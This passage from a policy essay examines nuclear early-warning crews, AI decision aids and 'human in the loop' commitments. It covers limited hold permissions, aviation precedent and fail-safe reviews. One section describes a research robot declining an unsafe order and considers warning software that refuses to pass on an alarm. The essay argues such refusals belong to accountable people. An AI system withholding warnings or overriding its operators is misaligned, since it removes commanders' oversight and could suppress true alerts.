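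Vaddi thinks that American safety culture has made the old kinds of false alarm and accident much less likely. But the improvements he describes are in warheads and missiles, such as explosives that are harder to set off by accident, so they would not stop warning software from misreading a cloud.

A better reply from defenders of strict procedure is that a planned response can sometimes handle an unforeseen fault. In November 1979, the crews compared the display with the sensors and exposed a fault that nobody had predicted. A rule can require that comparison for every alarm.

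This narrows the case for discretion to situations where no general check is available, the check is inconclusive, or the rules demand action before the check can finish. The Soviet officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s may have been in one of these situations. If their rules had allowed them to query the order and wait briefly, they could have done so openly, and their commanders would have known that about thirty centres had doubts.

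Delay may also have value in itself. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can calm it, partly by leaving time for diplomacy. The roundtable's report contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats adopting AI as a race. The argument applies better to leaders than to warning crews, who could use two extra minutes to look at a sensor picture but not to negotiate.

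And operators can use discretion badly, as Lieutenant Tyler did at Pearl Harbor.

### Gaining time so that less depends on the operator

Another view is that the debate should start with the country's nuclear posture, not with operators' discretion. If two minutes in one warning post can make the difference between an accidental war and a lost deterrent, the country has chosen a bad posture. On this view, leaders should plan to wait, and pay for forces and command posts that can survive the delay. This was roughly Odom's advice after the 1980 alarms. Such a plan also makes an operator less likely to start a war by believing a false alarm or to prevent retaliation by doubting a true warning.

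This is probably the best long-term answer, but AI could make it easier or harder to achieve. Vaddi thinks AI might detect an attack and combine intelligence faster, giving a president a few more minutes. Participants at the roundtable worried that AI might help an attacker find forces that are now hidden. ChinaTalk's discussion raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans transparent. If submarines became easy to find, waiting would be much less safe for a country that planned to do so.

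Changing forces and doctrine also takes years, and operators have no say in it. Even a country that plans to ride out an attack must decide within minutes whether to move its leaders and get its bombers into the air. A slower posture makes an operator's mistake less harmful, but the operator still needs to know what to do when an alarm comes.

### Permission in one direction

One compromise is to let operators depart from procedure to check or wait, but never to move closer to launch. An operator could delay a step, request another sensor's data or ask for an order to be confirmed, but could not skip a check, raise a confidence grade without the required evidence or act on an order before validating it.

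Suppose the rules allow a hold of two minutes. Let *q* again be the share of alarms that are false, and *c* the probability that the hold exposes a false alarm in time. Let *F* be the harm from taking the step on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm from delaying it during a real attack. The hold does more good than harm if:

*q* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

or, rearranged:

*L* / *F* < *c* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

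The table uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which a satellite alarm is true about 0.1 percent of the time in peacetime and 84 percent in a crisis. It shows how much harm the delay could do, as a multiple of *F*, before the hold stopped being worthwhile.

| Chance that the hold exposes a false alarm | Peacetime | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | about 100 | 0.02 |
| 50 percent | about 500 | 0.10 |
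| 90 percent | about 900 | 0.17 |

The earlier condition for rejecting an alarm outright included *M*, the harm from missing a real attack. A hold that expires replaces *M* with *L*, which is usually much smaller because the step is only delayed. That is the main advantage of a hold over advice to skip the step.

One objection is that delay can be fatal too. When a coastal radar detects a submarine-launched missile, two minutes may be most of the time left, so *L* can be nearly as large as *M*. Holds could also add up. If three posts each held in turn for two minutes during an intercontinental attack, they would use six of the roughly eight to twelve minutes available for assessment, the conference call and orders. The rules would therefore need to limit the total hold time across the whole chain and allow no hold when the flight time is short.

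The more cautious choice is also not always obvious. If bomber crews stay in bed, a president who is about to lose the bombers has more reason to launch something early, so starting the engines may make it easier to wait. Withholding a report leaves the leader less time to decide, and the Soviet preliminary command was partly a way to preserve retaliation without launching yet. A better test is whether a step leaves the leader more or less able to wait. By that test, reports and most protective moves should go ahead, while steps that bring forces closer to firing are better candidates for a hold.

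The test is inconclusive when a protective move could provoke the other side, as it might in a crisis. In the crisis column, a hold with an even chance of exposing a false alarm is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than about a tenth as much harm as a mistaken alert. Nobody can measure either harm well, least of all an operator during an alarm, so the people who write the procedure would have to decide in advance which steps an operator may hold.

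One-way permission could also leave a crew waiting indefinitely during a real attack if the first explosions destroyed the confirming radar, because the operator is never allowed to skip a check. An expiry time on the hold prevents this. The report would already have gone up the chain of command, and when the hold ended the operator would add that the radar check was impossible. This is safer than the crisis rule Blair described, which would have treated the loss of the radar as a sign of attack.

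The expiry time also limits what an enemy can gain by jamming a sensor. Jamming might trigger a hold, but it would delay the step by two minutes at most. If the hold lasted until the check succeeded, jamming could block the step indefinitely.

### Aircraft captains and robots that refuse orders

American aviation regulations allow a captain to deviate from flight rules as far as needed to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. The Federal Aviation Administration can then demand a written report. Captains also have a duty to follow collision advisories, so a profession can expect obedience in one well-studied situation and still allow judgment in others.

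An airline captain, however, controls the aircraft, shares the passengers' fate and usually finds out whether the emergency was real, whereas a warning operator supplies evidence for other people's decisions and has never seen a real attack. A captain's permission also covers any kind of departure, including faster and riskier action. The requirement to explain a departure afterwards suits missile warning much better than the open-ended permission does.

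In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University described a robot that checks several conditions before obeying an order, including whether it can carry out the order, whether the speaker has the authority to give it, and whether obeying would violate a norm such as safety. In a demonstration, a person told the robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. The robot declined and explained why, then walked after the person promised to catch it.

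The person received a specific reason and could answer it, which is the useful part for missile warning. An aid could do something similar by displaying, "Hold available: second radar reports in 40 seconds." But the robot was safe as long as it stayed on the table, whereas software that refused to transmit an alarm might suppress a true warning. It would also have authority to act, so it would no longer be a decision aid. Any refusal should come from a person whom a commander can question.

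### What governments have promised

The United States first promised human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, which commits it to keeping a "human in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions" that the President makes on nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials had found an early version of the idea strange because they could not see why anyone would let AI make such a decision. Britain and France adopted similar wording later in 2022.

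Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, traces the same language into two later documents: the original February 2023 version of the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the non-binding Blueprint for Action from a 2024 international summit on military AI. The final Political Declaration, which the State Department issued in November 2023, left out the nuclear sentence but kept general commitments to train personnel to reduce automation bias and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

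On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the American one because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Vaddi described it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and would not call it an agreement. Speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, Donald Trump had not rescinded it. Saltini found no similar statement from Russia, although she reports that Russian experts agree human judgment should remain central. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the overall result "modest progress".

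American law also concentrates on the President's decision. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section mentions early-warning networks only as something AI could help to secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists the notable nuclear provisions in the following year's act, which became law on 18 December 2025, and none of them concerns AI.

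The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The systems it covers would need human supervision, a way to intervene or switch to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

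The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Salem, 2026, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a Senate text that only the committee had approved, so the committee's ban was still a proposal at that point.

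None of these commitments addresses an operator who rejects an aid's assessment. The word "informing" in the 2022 policy comes closest, since a warning report informs the President's decision. But an operator who passes on the aid's assessment without checking it is also a human in the loop. The Senate draft mainly covers the use of force, which doesn't include confirming or rejecting an alarm. Nothing in these texts gives operators a right to dissent, requires their dissent to reach the commander, or protects them from punishment afterwards. Classified procedures may do some of this, but the public commitments don't require it.

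The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also objects that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. The association's later article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. A government could start without a treaty by requiring its own warning posts to send every dissent along with the alarm.

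### Fail-safe reviews and crew training

The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take account of AI. Independence matters because, as Odom argued in 1980, the military should not review its own failures alone.

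A review could test permitted departures by replaying old alarms through the current procedures. The November 1979 false alarm would show whether a crew could still reach the direct sensor data, and the 1983 alarm would show whether a hold lasted long enough to look for a launch trail. Reviewers would also need to simulate real attacks, including some that begin with a few missiles or a jammed sensor, to find out how many minutes the holds take and whether an outsider could trigger them.

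The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report recommends testing how reliable the software is and how well people and AI perform together. Joint testing is especially relevant to a hold, because a good aid and a capable operator could still waste the time if each waited for the other. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems covered by the draft work under realistic conditions, but the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

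Crews need to practise starting a hold, running the check and releasing the step on time. Some of the alarms in this practice must be true, as in exercises that expose operators to an aid's failures. Commanders should take part too, because an operator's dissent is of little use to a commander who has never had to act on dissent.

Instructors should grade how the crew used the evidence it had, not just whether it guessed right. Otherwise a crew could earn top marks in any exercise full of false alarms by doubting everything. Real incidents need similar care. American aviation has a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since the 1970s, that protects pilots from some penalties when they promptly report unintentional violations. A classified equivalent for warning crews could collect mistaken holds as well as successful ones. Blair's story of the punished NORAD crew suggests that crews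 have an incentive to keep doubts private, which such a system would also weaken.
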